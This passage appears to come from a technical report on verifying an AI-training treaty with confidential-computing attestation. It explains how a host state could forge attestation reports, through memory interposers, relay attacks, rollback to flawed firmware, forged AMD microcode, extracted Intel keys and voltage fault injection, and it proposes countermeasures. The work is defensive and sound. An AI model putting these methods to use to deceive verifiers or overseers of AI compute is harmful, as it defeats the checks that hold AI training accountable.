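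The control record includes the launch measurement. De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced the measurement of a VM they controlled with that of a legitimate one. When their VM requested an attestation report, the TDX module issued a valid one containing the false measurement.

#### Consequences at the declared site

The stronger mode is useful to a cloud customer, who mainly worries that the provider will break into a running VM. It is much less useful to a treaty verifier, because the host state doesn't need to break into the approved VM if it can run a training program in another VM and have the processor certify that VM as the approved one.

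Several precautions against TEE.fail also fail here, where every signature in the chain is authentic and only the measurement is wrong. A list of declared machines does not help, because the report comes from a declared machine. Tying the GPU's evidence firmly to the CPU's does not help either, because the false VM can hold a genuine encrypted session with a genuine GPU in the same server. It can also put any hash of model weights into the field that Intel reserves for the VM's own data.

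This attack exposes the host state to detection. Because the state forges the measurement without stealing a key, it would need a device in every server that it wants to misreport, and the device would normally have to stay there while the server runs. With eight accelerators to a server, training on 5,000 of the 20,000 accelerators would take 625 devices, or about $100,000 in parts. A state could easily afford that, but it would find it harder to hide 625 circuit boards from an inspector who may open the servers, and to keep the technicians who fitted them quiet.

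On AMD's SEV-SNP, De Meulemeester and colleagues describe interfering with protected VMs but not forging an attestation report. This gives a verifier little reassurance, because BadRAM and Battering RAM both forged reports on AMD, and the processors still don't check that data read from memory is current.

| | BadRAM | Battering RAM | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Method | Module reports a false size | Device redirects addresses after start-up | Device drops writes |
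| Memory | Configuration data on the module | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Guarantee that failed | Freshness, through an alias | Integrity and freshness, through an alias | Freshness |
| Main result for a forger | False measurement on SEV-SNP | False measurement on SEV-SNP; access to SGX enclaves | False measurement on TDX |
| Caught by a check at start-up | Yes | No | No |

### What could restore freshness

The direct remedy is to restore the integrity tree that the original SGX used. *SecScale* is one academic attempt to make this kind of protection practical for server-sized memory, but the Intel and AMD server processors in use today lack it.

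A treaty would not need an integrity tree over the whole memory, because the records that DDRop corrupted are small. A launch measurement in TDX is 48 bytes, so a processor could keep thousands of them inside the chip. Page tables need roughly 8 bytes for every 4 kilobytes of memory, or about 2 gigabytes for a terabyte. That is 16 times the 128 megabytes that early SGX protected, and two more levels of the tree would cover it. Johnson and colleagues write that Intel did not design SGX around a single form of memory protection, so a mixed design seems possible. It would still require new processors, so it would not protect the 5,000 CPUs already at the declared site.

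In the meantime, new firmware might help by having the TDX module read each new table back from memory before using it, which would reveal a dropped write. This would protect only the writes that the module checks, and an attacker whose device can drop any write could look for others.

The verifier can limit what the host state gains by restoring old data. If the approved VM reports its running total every hour, the verifier can store the last figure and reject any later report with a lower one. Each time the host state restored old data, it could then hide at most the work done since the last report, and frequent unexplained stalls in the total would look suspicious. This check protects an approved program's data but is useless against a false VM, which can report any total.

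Even a complete tree would miss some attacks. *CacheWarp* describes an attack on SEV-SNP in which the hypervisor makes the processor discard changes still in its cache, so the VM continues with old data. The new value never leaves the processor, so a tree over main memory would not detect the attack. AMD dealt with CacheWarp through a microcode update. A tree would probably not have stopped *Mior* either, because that attack redirected the security processor's reads and writes from main memory to a device the attacker controlled.

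The remaining approach is to keep the interposer out physically, with an enclosure around the server or with memory that has no slot.

### The memory of Grace and Vera

Many current NVIDIA GPUs are paired with NVIDIA's own CPUs instead of Intel or AMD processors. The company's largest systems combine Blackwell GPUs with the Grace CPU and Rubin GPUs with the newer Vera. Both CPUs use LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also used in phones and laptops, so none of the published interposers would fit them.

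NVIDIA solders Grace's memory, which leaves no slot for an interposer, but this does little for a verifier because Grace cannot run confidential VMs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* reports that Vera, unlike Grace, includes Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture, the counterpart to TDX and SEV-SNP. On a Grace machine, the host's own software can read and change the program that hashes the weights, so the state doesn't need to touch the memory bus. The GPU can still attest to its identity and firmware, but the CPU cannot attest to the program that controls the GPU. An agreement that covers Grace machines would need other evidence of which model they run.

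Vera adds confidential VMs but makes the memory easier to reach. NVIDIA says that each VM has its own encryption key and that the link between CPU and GPU is encrypted and authenticated. It also says that Vera replaces soldered memory with modules that technicians can exchange in the field, which it presents as a maintenance advantage. Each board takes eight of these modules, and an interposer goes between a module and the board.

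NVIDIA's description does not mention authentication tags or freshness for this memory. A Vera CPU can have up to 1.5 terabytes of it, and Intel judged the overhead of a tree too high for a smaller amount, so a tree over all of Vera's memory seems unlikely. If Vera has no freshness protection, an attacker could in principle drop or replay writes undetected, but how much they could forge would depend on where the CPU keeps its measurements and page tables.

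An interposer for Vera may be difficult to build because the memory modules run at up to 9,600 million transfers per second and rely on very short electrical paths, which an extra board would lengthen. Nobody has published one. But building an interposer for DDR5 was also supposed to be too difficult, and the parts for DDRop cost $159. Before accepting a site built on Vera, a verifier would want NVIDIA to state whether the memory has integrity and freshness protection, and whether the launch measurement ever leaves the chip.

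## Relayed reports and the question of where the hardware is

A relay attack misrepresents which machine a signed statement came from. It leaves the processor alone, whereas an interposer can make the processor sign a false statement. When the verifier sends a random number to accelerator 7,412, the host state forwards it to another accelerator that runs the declared software, then returns that accelerator's report. The signature is genuine and the hashes are correct, and the random number doesn't expose the relay because a real chip has just signed it.

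The host state gains more from relaying reports if the verifier doesn't track individual devices. Suppose the verifier challenges every accelerator once an hour and accepts a report from any genuine H100. If an H100 needs one second to produce a report, six honest accelerators could answer for all 20,000. But every GPU has its own certificate, so a verifier with a list of the declared GPUs would notice the same six answering. Each listed accelerator then has to sign its own report, and the host state can lie only about where that accelerator is and what it is connected to.

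### GPU reports borrowed from another machine

Goodin reports that NVIDIA GPUs do not tie an attestation report to a particular confidential VM. A host can therefore combine a CPU quote from one computer with a GPU report from another. Chuang and colleagues did this in TEE.fail, pairing forged quotes with a borrowed GPU report for both the chat interface mentioned earlier and a tool that hosts Jupyter notebooks (documents containing runnable code).

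A genuine approved VM could prevent this because it sets up the encrypted session with its GPU and can check that the same GPU signed the report. The TEE.fail demonstration had no such VM. The quote attesting that trustworthy code was running was forged, and the verifier had no other evidence that anything had compared the two GPUs.

Vendors have started to combine the two checks. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks a confidential VM and its NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure. Kostal (2026), in *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, proposes a standard format for such results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The draft requires the verifier to establish that the CPU, the VM and the GPUs are cryptographically bound together before it releases any secrets, so that nobody can substitute a component.

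At the declared site, a sound binding would force the host state to connect a real GPU, in confidential mode, to whatever it presents as the approved VM. The state could still use DDRop or a stolen CPU key to pass off another program as that VM.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

A similar problem arises when the verifier contacts the approved VM over a network. It must confirm that its encrypted connection ends inside the VM that signed the report and not at a computer in between. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys. In one form of attested TLS, the server sends its attestation report during the handshake, and the report's field for the VM's own data contains a value from that handshake.

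*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines seven choices for that value using ProVerif, a tool that analyses formal models of protocols.

| Value placed in the report | Known users |
|---|---|
| 1. Random number from the client's handshake message | Early version of Meta's private AI service |
| 2. Separate random number, sent for attestation | None listed |
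| 3. Early exporter, a value TLS derives at the start of the handshake | None listed |
| 4. Server's public key | None listed |
| 5. Methods 2 and 3 together | None listed |
| 6. Methods 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
| 7. Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | An early version of an IETF draft, since withdrawn |

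All seven allow relay attacks, in which the attacker keeps one connection open to the client and another to the genuine TEE. If the report contains only the client's random number, the attacker passes that number on and gets back a report that contains it. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which the analysis assumes can leak. Weak random numbers could cause such a leak. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although nobody has shown that this exposed a TLS key. A host state can get the key more directly. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract an application's private key from its enclave.

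The remedy is to put a value in the report that depends on the secret the two sides share. The attacker's two connections have different secrets, so a report made for one does not match the other. Sardar and colleagues found that it may be impossible, during the handshake alone, to bind a report strongly to the keys that protect application data, so they recommend attesting immediately after the handshake. Sardar says in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that formal analysis of the proposed replacement is still under way.

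Sardar (2026) notes that an extensive review by the security company Trail of Bits, which did not use formal methods, missed the flaw in the first version of Meta's system. The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. By September 2026 several projects had archived their code or changed to attestation after the handshake, but Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which Meta uses for WhatsApp.

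Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a reply from a confidential-computing company, argues that the researchers broke one protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That seems right, and a treaty could require the safer order from the start. The verifier would then know that its connection ends in the TEE that signed the report, but not which building the TEE is in.

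### Signatures about ownership and location

After WireTap and TEE.fail, companies looked for ways to show that a machine is in a guarded data center. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic proof that the attesting hardware is in a facility run by an identifiable provider. Such proofs need a way to recognize a machine, and Sakurai recommends the processor's unique identifier because attestation keys change with every security update.

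**Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA)** uses the server's TPM as a second witness beside the CPU. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a longer account from the company that developed the protocol, gives the steps for a rented physical server:

1. As the server starts, Intel's launch hardware measures the host software and records the results in the TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved ones. A certificate from the data center's owner links the TPM to the owner's machines.
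3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier sends fresh random numbers to both, then checks that the hash matches and that measurements covered by both reports agree.

These checks should expose an operator that runs the VM in a basement and forwards the TPM's part of the attestation to a server in a reputable data center. Unlike a simple statement of ownership, DCEA also gives evidence about the hypervisor. It is a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX, and it requires TPM functions that many cloud providers do not offer customers.

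**Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE)** is Intel's simpler proposal. The owner signs a statement that it owns the platform with a given identifier. The certificate accompanying the platform's quotes contains the same identifier, so the verifier only has to compare the two. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from July, defines the format, and Intel has released open-source tools to create and check endorsements. The draft covers only SGX and TDX, not AMD processors or the GPUs.

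According to the draft, an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, and the format has no way to revoke an individual endorsement. It relies instead on expiry dates. Intel's tool sets these five years ahead by default, whereas the site in the example would need only fifteen days to cross the EU's training threshold.

**The Proof of Cloud Alliance** is building a shared register, which its member zkVerify (2025) describes as a public list linking hardware identifiers to verified facilities. Several members check and sign every entry. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reviewed the alliance's progress in the first half of 2026. Only the first level was running, in which people confirm that a provider controls a given machine. Continuous monitoring and cryptographic checks based on DCEA were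 still planned, and outsiders could not yet query the register.

| Proposal | Who signs | What it proves | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined CPU and GPU check | A verification service | Both devices passed; they belong together only if the evidence binds them | Intel service available; Azure format in draft |
| DCEA | CPU maker and data-center owner | The VM runs on a server whose TPM the owner certified | Prototype |
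| POE | The owner or a delegate | The platform belongs to a named owner | Draft format and open-source tools |
| Proof of Cloud register | Several alliance members | Members linked the processor to a facility | Human checks only, in the first half of the year |

### When the operator answers to the host state

DCEA and POE identify the operator so that customers can decide whether to trust it. At the declared site, the operator is the host state or obeys it, so a truthful endorsement would show the verifier only that the suspect owns the machine. The operator could also endorse machines at any location. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a colluding operator could move an endorsed machine out of its facility, and the machine would keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expired or somebody updated the inventory.

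DCEA's extra evidence about the hypervisor does not solve this. Rezabek and colleagues say a verifier has to trust the provider's physical protection and its TPM certificates. A host state could certify a TPM in a hidden hall as easily as one at the declared site.

A register compiled by the verifier's own inspectors avoids this dependence. Bronk and colleagues let someone other than the owner sign an endorsement, so an inspectorate could in principle use Intel's format. Sakurai's scheme would suit an inspectorate better because it also works with AMD and Arm processors and lets the signer revoke a certificate without waiting for the vendor. The check adds about five milliseconds to each verification.

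If an inspector enrols a server by asking for its identifier over the site's network, the host state could relay that request too. The inspector would instead have to connect directly to each server while it is isolated, and record its CPUs and GPUs together. At ten minutes per server, ten inspectors would need about five working days to enrol the site's 2,500 servers.

The host state can also undo some entries through a factory reset, which gives an Intel platform a new identifier. This is useful when an honest owner sells a machine, but here it would cancel the inspectors' endorsement and give the state a reason to request another visit. The inspectors should therefore record permanent processor identifiers, and the agreement should require the state to explain any unannounced reset.

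Such a register would stop an unlisted machine from answering in place of a listed one. But it describes the site only on the day of the visit, so it cannot show that a server is still there, or that nobody has since fitted an interposer or extracted its key. Seals and random inspections would have to cover the time between visits.

### What timing can establish

No signal travels faster than light, whoever runs the data center. If a reply arrives quickly, the machine that sent it must be close:

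distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed in fibre

Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* used this speed to locate a rented B200 from 169 measuring stations around the world. The nearest station got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the server within 79 kilometres of it. After discarding one station whose result was physically impossible, the paper placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed location and ruled out all eleven false locations tested. For a V100, with fewer stations nearby, the figure was 270 kilometres.

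A host can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early. A fast reply is therefore evidence that a machine is near the station, while a slow one does not show that the machine is far away. The verifier would also need trusted stations close to the site, probably on the host state's territory. Even a radius of 44 kilometres could contain both the declared site and a secret one.

Relays remain a problem because the experiment timed replies from a network port, and the GPU behind that port could be somewhere else. The researchers try to solve this with a fingerprint of the chip, based on how long each of its processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. The fingerprint was stable over six hours of heavy load and told two GPUs apart without error, but these were different products. For chips of the same model, the researchers rely on earlier work.

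The fingerprinting method is presented as a check on cooperative hosts, but a state that hosts the hardware is not a cooperative host. It could measure an accelerator's fingerprint itself and return the recorded values from another computer. Ordinary software measurements have no obvious protection against this, although nobody appears to have tested the attack.

Timing the signature itself would be better evidence, but signing is slow. Sakurai cites about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical TPM. If the verifier counted all of that as travel time, the chip could be up to 55,000 kilometres away, more than the Earth's circumference. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but it could not detect a relay that adds less delay than the normal variation in that time. A relay to the next building adds only microseconds. And once the host state has extracted a signing key, it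 can put a copy wherever the verifier expects the chip to be.

### Keys that the manufacturer may hold

Even a register compiled by inspectors relies on certificates from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. A manufacturer that knows a chip's secrets can sign as that chip, and a government with jurisdiction over the manufacturer might compel it to do so.

AMD offers cloud providers an alternative key for signing reports. According to Sakurai, who cites AMD's specification, this key comes from a seed that AMD manages for each provider, so AMD could presumably recreate the key. Sakurai also says that TEE vendors in general know either the attestation key or the secret behind it. NVIDIA, however, says it keeps no copy of the H100's private device key.

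Compelled disclosure of attestation keys is conjecture. The Ritual engineer argues in the essay that Intel and AMD "almost certainly retain the root key material" for every CPU, and that the US government could demand keys through a national security letter, an order for records that the recipient must keep secret. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The engineer calls the argument speculative, cites no case in which a chip maker surrendered attestation keys, and does not establish that an order for records could cover a signing key.

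The essay is mainly about reading customers' data. To do that, a government would need the cloud operator's help as well as the chip's keys. Forging an attestation report requires only the signing key, so attacking treaty verification is simpler.

If the manufacturer is in the host state, the verifier must consider that the state may hold keys for all 20,000 accelerators and 5,000 CPUs. If the manufacturer is in the verifier's state, the host must consider that its rival could fabricate reports of a violation, or have the manufacturer revoke certificates so that compliant machines fail attestation. Neither side could prove its suspicion, so a disputed report would do little to resolve the disagreement.

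Inspectors could reduce the manufacturer's power by recording public keys on their first visit. An H100's device key stays the same for the life of the chip, so the verifier would notice if NVIDIA later certified a substitute key. This works less well for Intel's CPUs, whose keys change with security updates. It fails if the manufacturer kept a copy of the original private key.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest deriving root keys from tiny physical differences between chips, using circuits called physical unclonable functions. The manufacturer would then not need to install or keep a key. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, a project to build a signing chip on this principle is a four-year programme, and a complete TEE of this kind is still further off.

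## Firmware rollback and flaws that cannot be patched

Many of the defences described so far require the host state to run up-to-date firmware. The state can get around them with firmware rollback, which means loading an older version that the vendor signed before anyone knew of its flaw. The signature shows who issued the firmware and remains valid after a newer version comes out, so a chip that checks only signatures will start the old one.

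### How an old version exposes a valid key

Suppose version 1 of a chip's firmware has a flaw that lets an attacker read the chip's signing key, and version 2 fixes the flaw. The chip derives that key from its fuses alone, so the key is the same under both versions.

1. The verifier requires version 2, and the host state installs it on every server.
2. The state takes a server out of service and reinstalls version 1. The chip finds a valid signature and starts it.
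3. The state uses the flaw to read the signing key.
4. The state reinstalls version 2 and puts the server back.

The server now runs version 2, and an inspector who examined it would find nothing wrong. But the state can use any other computer to sign reports that also list version 2.

A version counter stored in fuses blocks step 2. Nobody can reset a set fuse, so the counter can only go up, and the chip's boot code refuses any firmware with a lower version number. The counter does not help if the state read the key before installing the update that advanced it.

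Version-derived keys, like those of SGX and the H100, don't prevent the state from rolling back to flawed firmware, but they make extracting a key from it much less useful, because the old version exposes only a key that the verifier no longer accepts. The state could still run old firmware between challenges and update again before the next one, so a verifier would want rollback prevention as well as version-derived keys.

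### AMD's first SEV processors

AMD's first EPYC server processors, code-named Naples, had neither. In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) studied how these processors attest under SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. Code in read-only memory starts the Platform Security Processor and loads its operating system, which then loads the SEV firmware. The researchers found a flaw in the operating system's signature check and used it to load modified SEV firmware and read the endorsement keys of three processors. They signed their paper's title with the stolen keys so that anyone could check the signatures against AMD's certificates.

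AMD had already released repaired firmware, but Naples accepted any earlier version signed with the same AMD key. The endorsement key came from the fuses alone and stayed valid for the life of the processor.

With a stolen key, a host could claim to protect a customer's VM while running it on a machine without SEV. The certificates would be genuine, and the host would calculate the expected hash itself. The key could come from any SEV processor, so the machine running the VM would not need to be flawed. With a list of declared processors, the state would again have to steal a key from each one, but on some motherboards it could install the modified firmware with ordinary update tools.

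AMD told the researchers that it could not update the code in read-only memory, but that a fuse setting could make the processor check firmware against a different key, which would stop old versions from loading. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had made this change. The change would not have protected endorsement keys that had already been stolen. SEV also let customers require a minimum version of its programming interface, but the SEV firmware itself enforced that requirement, and modified firmware could report any version.

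### Deriving the key in two stages

The paper proposes a different way to compute the endorsement key. KDF stands for a key derivation function, which nobody can feasibly reverse:

S₁ = KDF(operating system version, fused secret)

S₂ = KDF(SEV firmware version, S₁)

endorsement key = KDF(S₂)

The code in read-only memory computes S₁, and the hardware then blocks access to the fused secret. The operating system computes S₂ and passes only S₂ to the SEV firmware. Each stage takes the version number from the signed header of the software it loads, so the host cannot relabel an old version as a new one.

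Suppose a processor runs operating system version 3 and SEV firmware version 7, and a flaw in the SEV firmware exposes all its secrets. The attacker gets S₂ for that combination of versions. AMD then releases SEV firmware version 8, and the verifier starts to require it. To compute the new key, the attacker would need S₁, which the SEV firmware never received.

A flaw in the operating system would be worse, because the attacker would get S₁ for version 3 and could compute the key for any SEV firmware under that operating system, including versions that AMD has not released yet. AMD would have to raise the operating system's version to recover. A flaw in the read-only code would expose the fused secret, and no new version could repair that. Buhren and colleagues therefore argue for keeping this code as simple as possible.

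Each firmware version also needs a new certified key. In the proposal, AMD's server computes each processor's keys from the fused secret, so AMD would have to keep a copy of that secret. Intel appears to do something similar. *Intel encryption technology SGX* (heise online) reports, based on older documentation, that Intel stores every SGX processor's root provisioning key in a protected data center. The H100 needs no such copy because its device key certifies each new attestation key inside the GPU.

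AMD later adopted version-dependent keys for SEV-SNP.

### Forged microcode on AMD processors

A version number is useful only if the chip rejects code that the vendor did not sign. Google researchers found a flaw, now called EntrySign, that let them write their own microcode for AMD processors. Solar Designer (2025) quotes their explanation in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a post to a security mailing list.

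A digital signature covers a short hash of the microcode, so it is safe only if nobody can construct different microcode with the same hash. AMD computed this hash with CMAC, a function meant to let two parties who share a secret key detect tampering by outsiders. Anyone who knows the key can construct a different input with the same CMAC output.

All the processors must compute the same value for the same microcode, so they all contain the same key. Anyone who read the key from one chip could forge microcode for every processor that shared it. AMD had used an example key printed in a US government standard, and reused it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4.

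AMD says an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode and destroy the confidentiality and integrity of a VM protected by SEV-SNP. The host state has those rights on all its servers. In principle, it could start the approved VM unaltered and have the processor execute some of the VM's instructions wrongly, for example while the VM hashes the model weights. The attestation report would still correctly describe the program that started, but it would not show that the processor had executed it wrongly.

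#### Repairing a loader in read-only memory

The faulty check was in the processor's read-only memory, which AMD could not rewrite. AMD fixed it with new firmware for the Platform Security Processor, which starts before the main cores and replaces the checking routine before they can load any microcode.

According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the flaw affects Zen 1 through Zen 5, and updating the operating system alone cannot fully fix it. The machine's manufacturer has to supply the fix in a BIOS update. A machine with an old BIOS also cannot load microcode in the new format. The last microcode release it can use dates from October 2025, so it misses later security fixes.

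On processors with SEV-SNP, a VM can confirm the repair through its attestation report. AMD publishes minimum security versions for third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors. If the host state reinstalled an old BIOS, the report should show a lower version. The first two generations predate SEV-SNP. AMD lists repaired microcode for them but no attestation value, so a remote verifier could not confirm that the host had installed it.

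#### Who knew before the verifier

Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024 and published it 131 days later. At the rate assumed earlier, the declared site could have passed the EU's training threshold about nine times in that period. AMD gave its customers the fix in mid-December, about seven weeks before publication. In January the motherboard maker ASUS briefly mentioned the fix in a public list of BIOS changes. A host state with its own server manufacturers could have received the fix in December and tried to work out the flaw from it.

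Intel has used EntrySign to promote its own processors. In *Breaking the Root of Trust*, Bryant (2026) says Intel checks microcode with recommended hash functions and securely generated keys. Bryant counts ten hardware flaws that outsiders found in AMD's newest platforms since early 2023 and, for Intel products released in the same period, one outside discovery that required a change to an existing defence. A verifier choosing between the two companies should give this comparison limited weight because it comes from AMD's competitor and does not mention physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

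### Root keys from older Intel chips

A firmware update cannot replace a key that the manufacturer put into a chip's fuses or wiring. In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, announced the extraction of SGX's root provisioning key from an Intel processor. The processor uses this key to derive its attestation keys, including the provisioning certification key that TEE.fail recovered by a different method. Ermolov said that the root sealing key, which protects stored data, was also compromised.

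Both keys were still encrypted. In *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, Lauverjat explains that the processor decrypts them with a Global Wrapping Key built into its circuits. The fused keys differ from chip to chip, but all chips made from the same mask, the template for printing the circuits, share one wrapping key. Lauverjat, whose company sells products based on TEEs, concluded that there was no actual security issue and that nobody needed to act. Lauverjat also warned that attestation on these chips now depended on the wrapping key alone, and that a software flaw was more likely to expose that key than someone reading the circuits.

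Nineteen months later, on 31 March 2026, a Positive Technologies researcher reported extracting the Global Wrapping Key from a processor in the same Gemini Lake family. Intel (2026) confirms that this key decrypts the device-specific SGX key. An attacker with both keys could forge attestation for that chip. To do the same for any other chip from the same mask, the attacker would need only that chip's encrypted keys.

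#### Intel's reply

Intel gave much the same reply to each announcement. Intel (2024) says that the researchers had physical access to outdated, wrongly configured machines and used flaws that Intel had already fixed, some dating from 2017. The machines also lacked a write protection that manufacturers should switch on at the end of production. According to Intel, the 2026 finding affects SGX only on Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX.

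Positive Technologies disputes how fully Intel's fixes solve the problem. In 2025, between the two SGX announcements, it described a new way to use the old flaws to completely compromise several older chip families without soldering or altering the hardware. It says Intel rejected the report and refused to act. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) repeats that fully updated and properly configured systems are not susceptible.

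Intel's position seems reasonable for current servers. heise online also considers the 2024 result of little practical importance, because the chip was a discontinued low-cost Celeron. These announcements don't show that the 5,000 server CPUs at the declared site are vulnerable.

A host state can keep its machines outdated and wrongly configured on purpose. Intel's hardware-enforced protection, called Firmware Version Control, works only if the system manufacturer has enabled it, so a state could order servers without it. Intel recommends checking the configuration with an open-source tool, but the tool runs on the machine being checked, so the host could falsify its output before a remote verifier saw it.

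Such work can take years. According to heise online, Ermolov had spent about seven years working on the protected parts of Intel's processors by 2024. Positive Technologies has been on a US embargo list since 2021, and heise online cites a press report that the company was accused of helping Russian intelligence services with cyberattacks. A state may therefore find some of the expertise it needs in private companies.

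### Which flaws a verifier can see

Whether a vendor can repair a flaw matters less to a verifier than whether the attestation report shows the repair.

| Kind of flaw | Examples | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patchable, and the report shows the patch | EntrySign on processors with SEV-SNP | Require a minimum version |
| Patchable, but the report does not show the patch | The firmware flaws on Naples; EntrySign on the first two EPYC generations | Inspect the machines or exclude the model |
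| Fixed in read-only code or in built-in keys | The missing rollback check on Naples; the wrapping key on Gemini Lake | Exclude the model |

AMD publishes minimum attestation values for other fixes. Its bulletin on StackWarp, a flaw that lets a host corrupt part of a VM's state under SEV-SNP, lists them in a separate column.

A flaw in read-only memory can sometimes be repaired. AMD could repair the microcode loader because another processor with updatable firmware starts before it. Nothing updatable starts before the root of trust, so a flaw in its read-only code lasts for the life of the chip.

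On the H100 and Blackwell GPUs, that code belongs to the Foundation Security Processor. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* says it starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads. If its code wrongly accepted unsigned firmware, all 20,000 accelerators would have the same flaw. Gu and colleagues found that boards with an external microcontroller check the firmware a second time, but a host state could try to replace that separate chip. Even correct boot code can fail if an attacker disturbs the chip while the code runs.

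### What NVIDIA documents

NVIDIA describes its rollback protection most fully for its automotive chips, which have "ratchet" fuses. NVIDIA sets some of these fuses on the production line, and software cannot change them later. The maker of the finished product controls the others. The chip adds the values of the two sets to get its ratchet level. NVIDIA can raise its value when it finds a serious flaw, but that helps only chips it has not yet finished. Protection for chips already in use depends on the product maker's fuses.

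The documents for data-center GPUs are less specific. NVIDIA says it added firmware revocation in the two generations before Hopper, and it lists rollback among the threats that confidential mode covers. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that on Hopper server boards with firmware 1.8.0 or later, rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". That could mean the hardware blocks the older version, or only that NVIDIA will not help a customer who installs it.

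In September 2026, Krohn reported in *FACEB13D exploit* that researchers had lifted the limits NVIDIA's firmware placed on the computing power and memory of a related product, a restricted card built on the A100 die.

NVIDIA's attestation service gives a verifier several ways to recognise old firmware. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the service reports the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot and debugging are enabled, and whether the certificates for the lists of correct hashes have been revoked. NVIDIA can therefore withdraw a firmware version by revoking the certificate for its list of hashes, even if the GPU would still start that version.

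Another check compares the firmware identifier in the attestation key's certificate with the one in the report. Suppose the host state stole an attestation key while accelerator 7,412 ran old firmware. The certificate for that key contains the old firmware's identifier, so a forged report with the new identifier fails the check. But the state could put the old identifier in the report and pass, so the verifier also needs its own list of the identifiers it accepts.

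### What a verifier should require

The verifier should set minimum versions for every component its evidence depends on, including the CPU's firmware and microcode and the GPU's VBIOS and driver. It should accept only processors whose signing keys depend on the firmware version, a rule that would have excluded Naples from the start.

A verifier also needs current revocation data. Intel notes that this data still comes from NVIDIA's services when the verifier checks GPU reports locally. The agreement should set a maximum age for the data and specify how to treat a certificate that NVIDIA has put on hold. The attestation service flags such a certificate with a warning, and without a rule the host state could argue that a warning is not a failure.

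NVIDIA should state whether fuses enforce the minimum firmware version on its data-center GPUs, who can raise that minimum by blowing more fuses, and whether an owner can decline the update that does so. If a future attestation report included the value of this fuse counter, the verifier could see that an accelerator could no longer start old firmware. Without such a counter, frequent challenges and an encrypted session that breaks at every reset would limit how long the host state could run an old version unnoticed.

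The parties also need to agree in advance on what happens if somebody finds a flaw in the GPU's read-only code. A vendor can revoke the certificates of every affected chip, and the verifier would then reject all reports from those chips, honest or forged. All 20,000 accelerators at the declared site could fail attestation on the same day through no fault of the host state. The agreement would have to settle who pays for replacements and whether the site may keep running under inspection until they arrive.

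## Fault injection and reading keys out of silicon

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip's operation. At the right moment, a disturbance can make an NVIDIA GPU start unsigned firmware even if its boot code has no errors. Because the attack exploits the chip's physics rather than a software mistake, a firmware update rarely removes the weakness. A host state can also try to read a signing key out of the silicon by measuring the chip from outside, shining light through it or taking it apart.

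### How a brief disturbance defeats a check

A processor computes correctly only within certain ranges of voltage, clock speed, temperature and electromagnetic field. If the voltage dips too far for a moment, some transistors fail to switch in time. The processor may then store a wrong bit, garble an instruction or skip one.

A skipped instruction can be enough to defeat a signature check, because even the strongest cryptography ends in a simple decision:

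1. Work out whether the signature is valid.
2. If it is not, jump to the routine that halts the chip.
3. Start the firmware.

If a fault suppresses the jump in step 2, the chip starts the unsigned firmware. MITRE's *TID-105*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, notes that the attacker needs physical access and usually many trials. A host state has physical access and can run trials for months.

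A fault can also expose a key by producing a wrong result. The classic case is RSA, a signature method whose public number N is the product of two secret primes. To save time, many programs compute the signature separately for each prime and then combine the results. With the primes 5 and 11, N is 55. Suppose the correct signature is 18, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 7 when divided by 11. A fault in the calculation for 11 changes the 7 to an 8, and the combined signature becomes 8. The two signatures differ by 10. The largest number that divides both 10 and 55 is 5, which is one of the secret primes. A computer can find this common divisor almost instantly, even for primes of 300 digits.

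Most attestation keys use ECDSA, which has no secret primes to find this way. The most damaging fault attack on attestation instead targeted a check at start-up.

### Voltage faults on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA processors

Modern processors let the operating system lower their voltage to save power. In the 2019 Plundervolt attack, researchers used this feature to cause errors inside Intel's SGX enclaves. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) describes Intel's fix. Updates allow the BIOS to switch the feature off, and SGX attestation reports whether it is off. A verifier that requires it to be off is protected against Plundervolt, which works through software alone.

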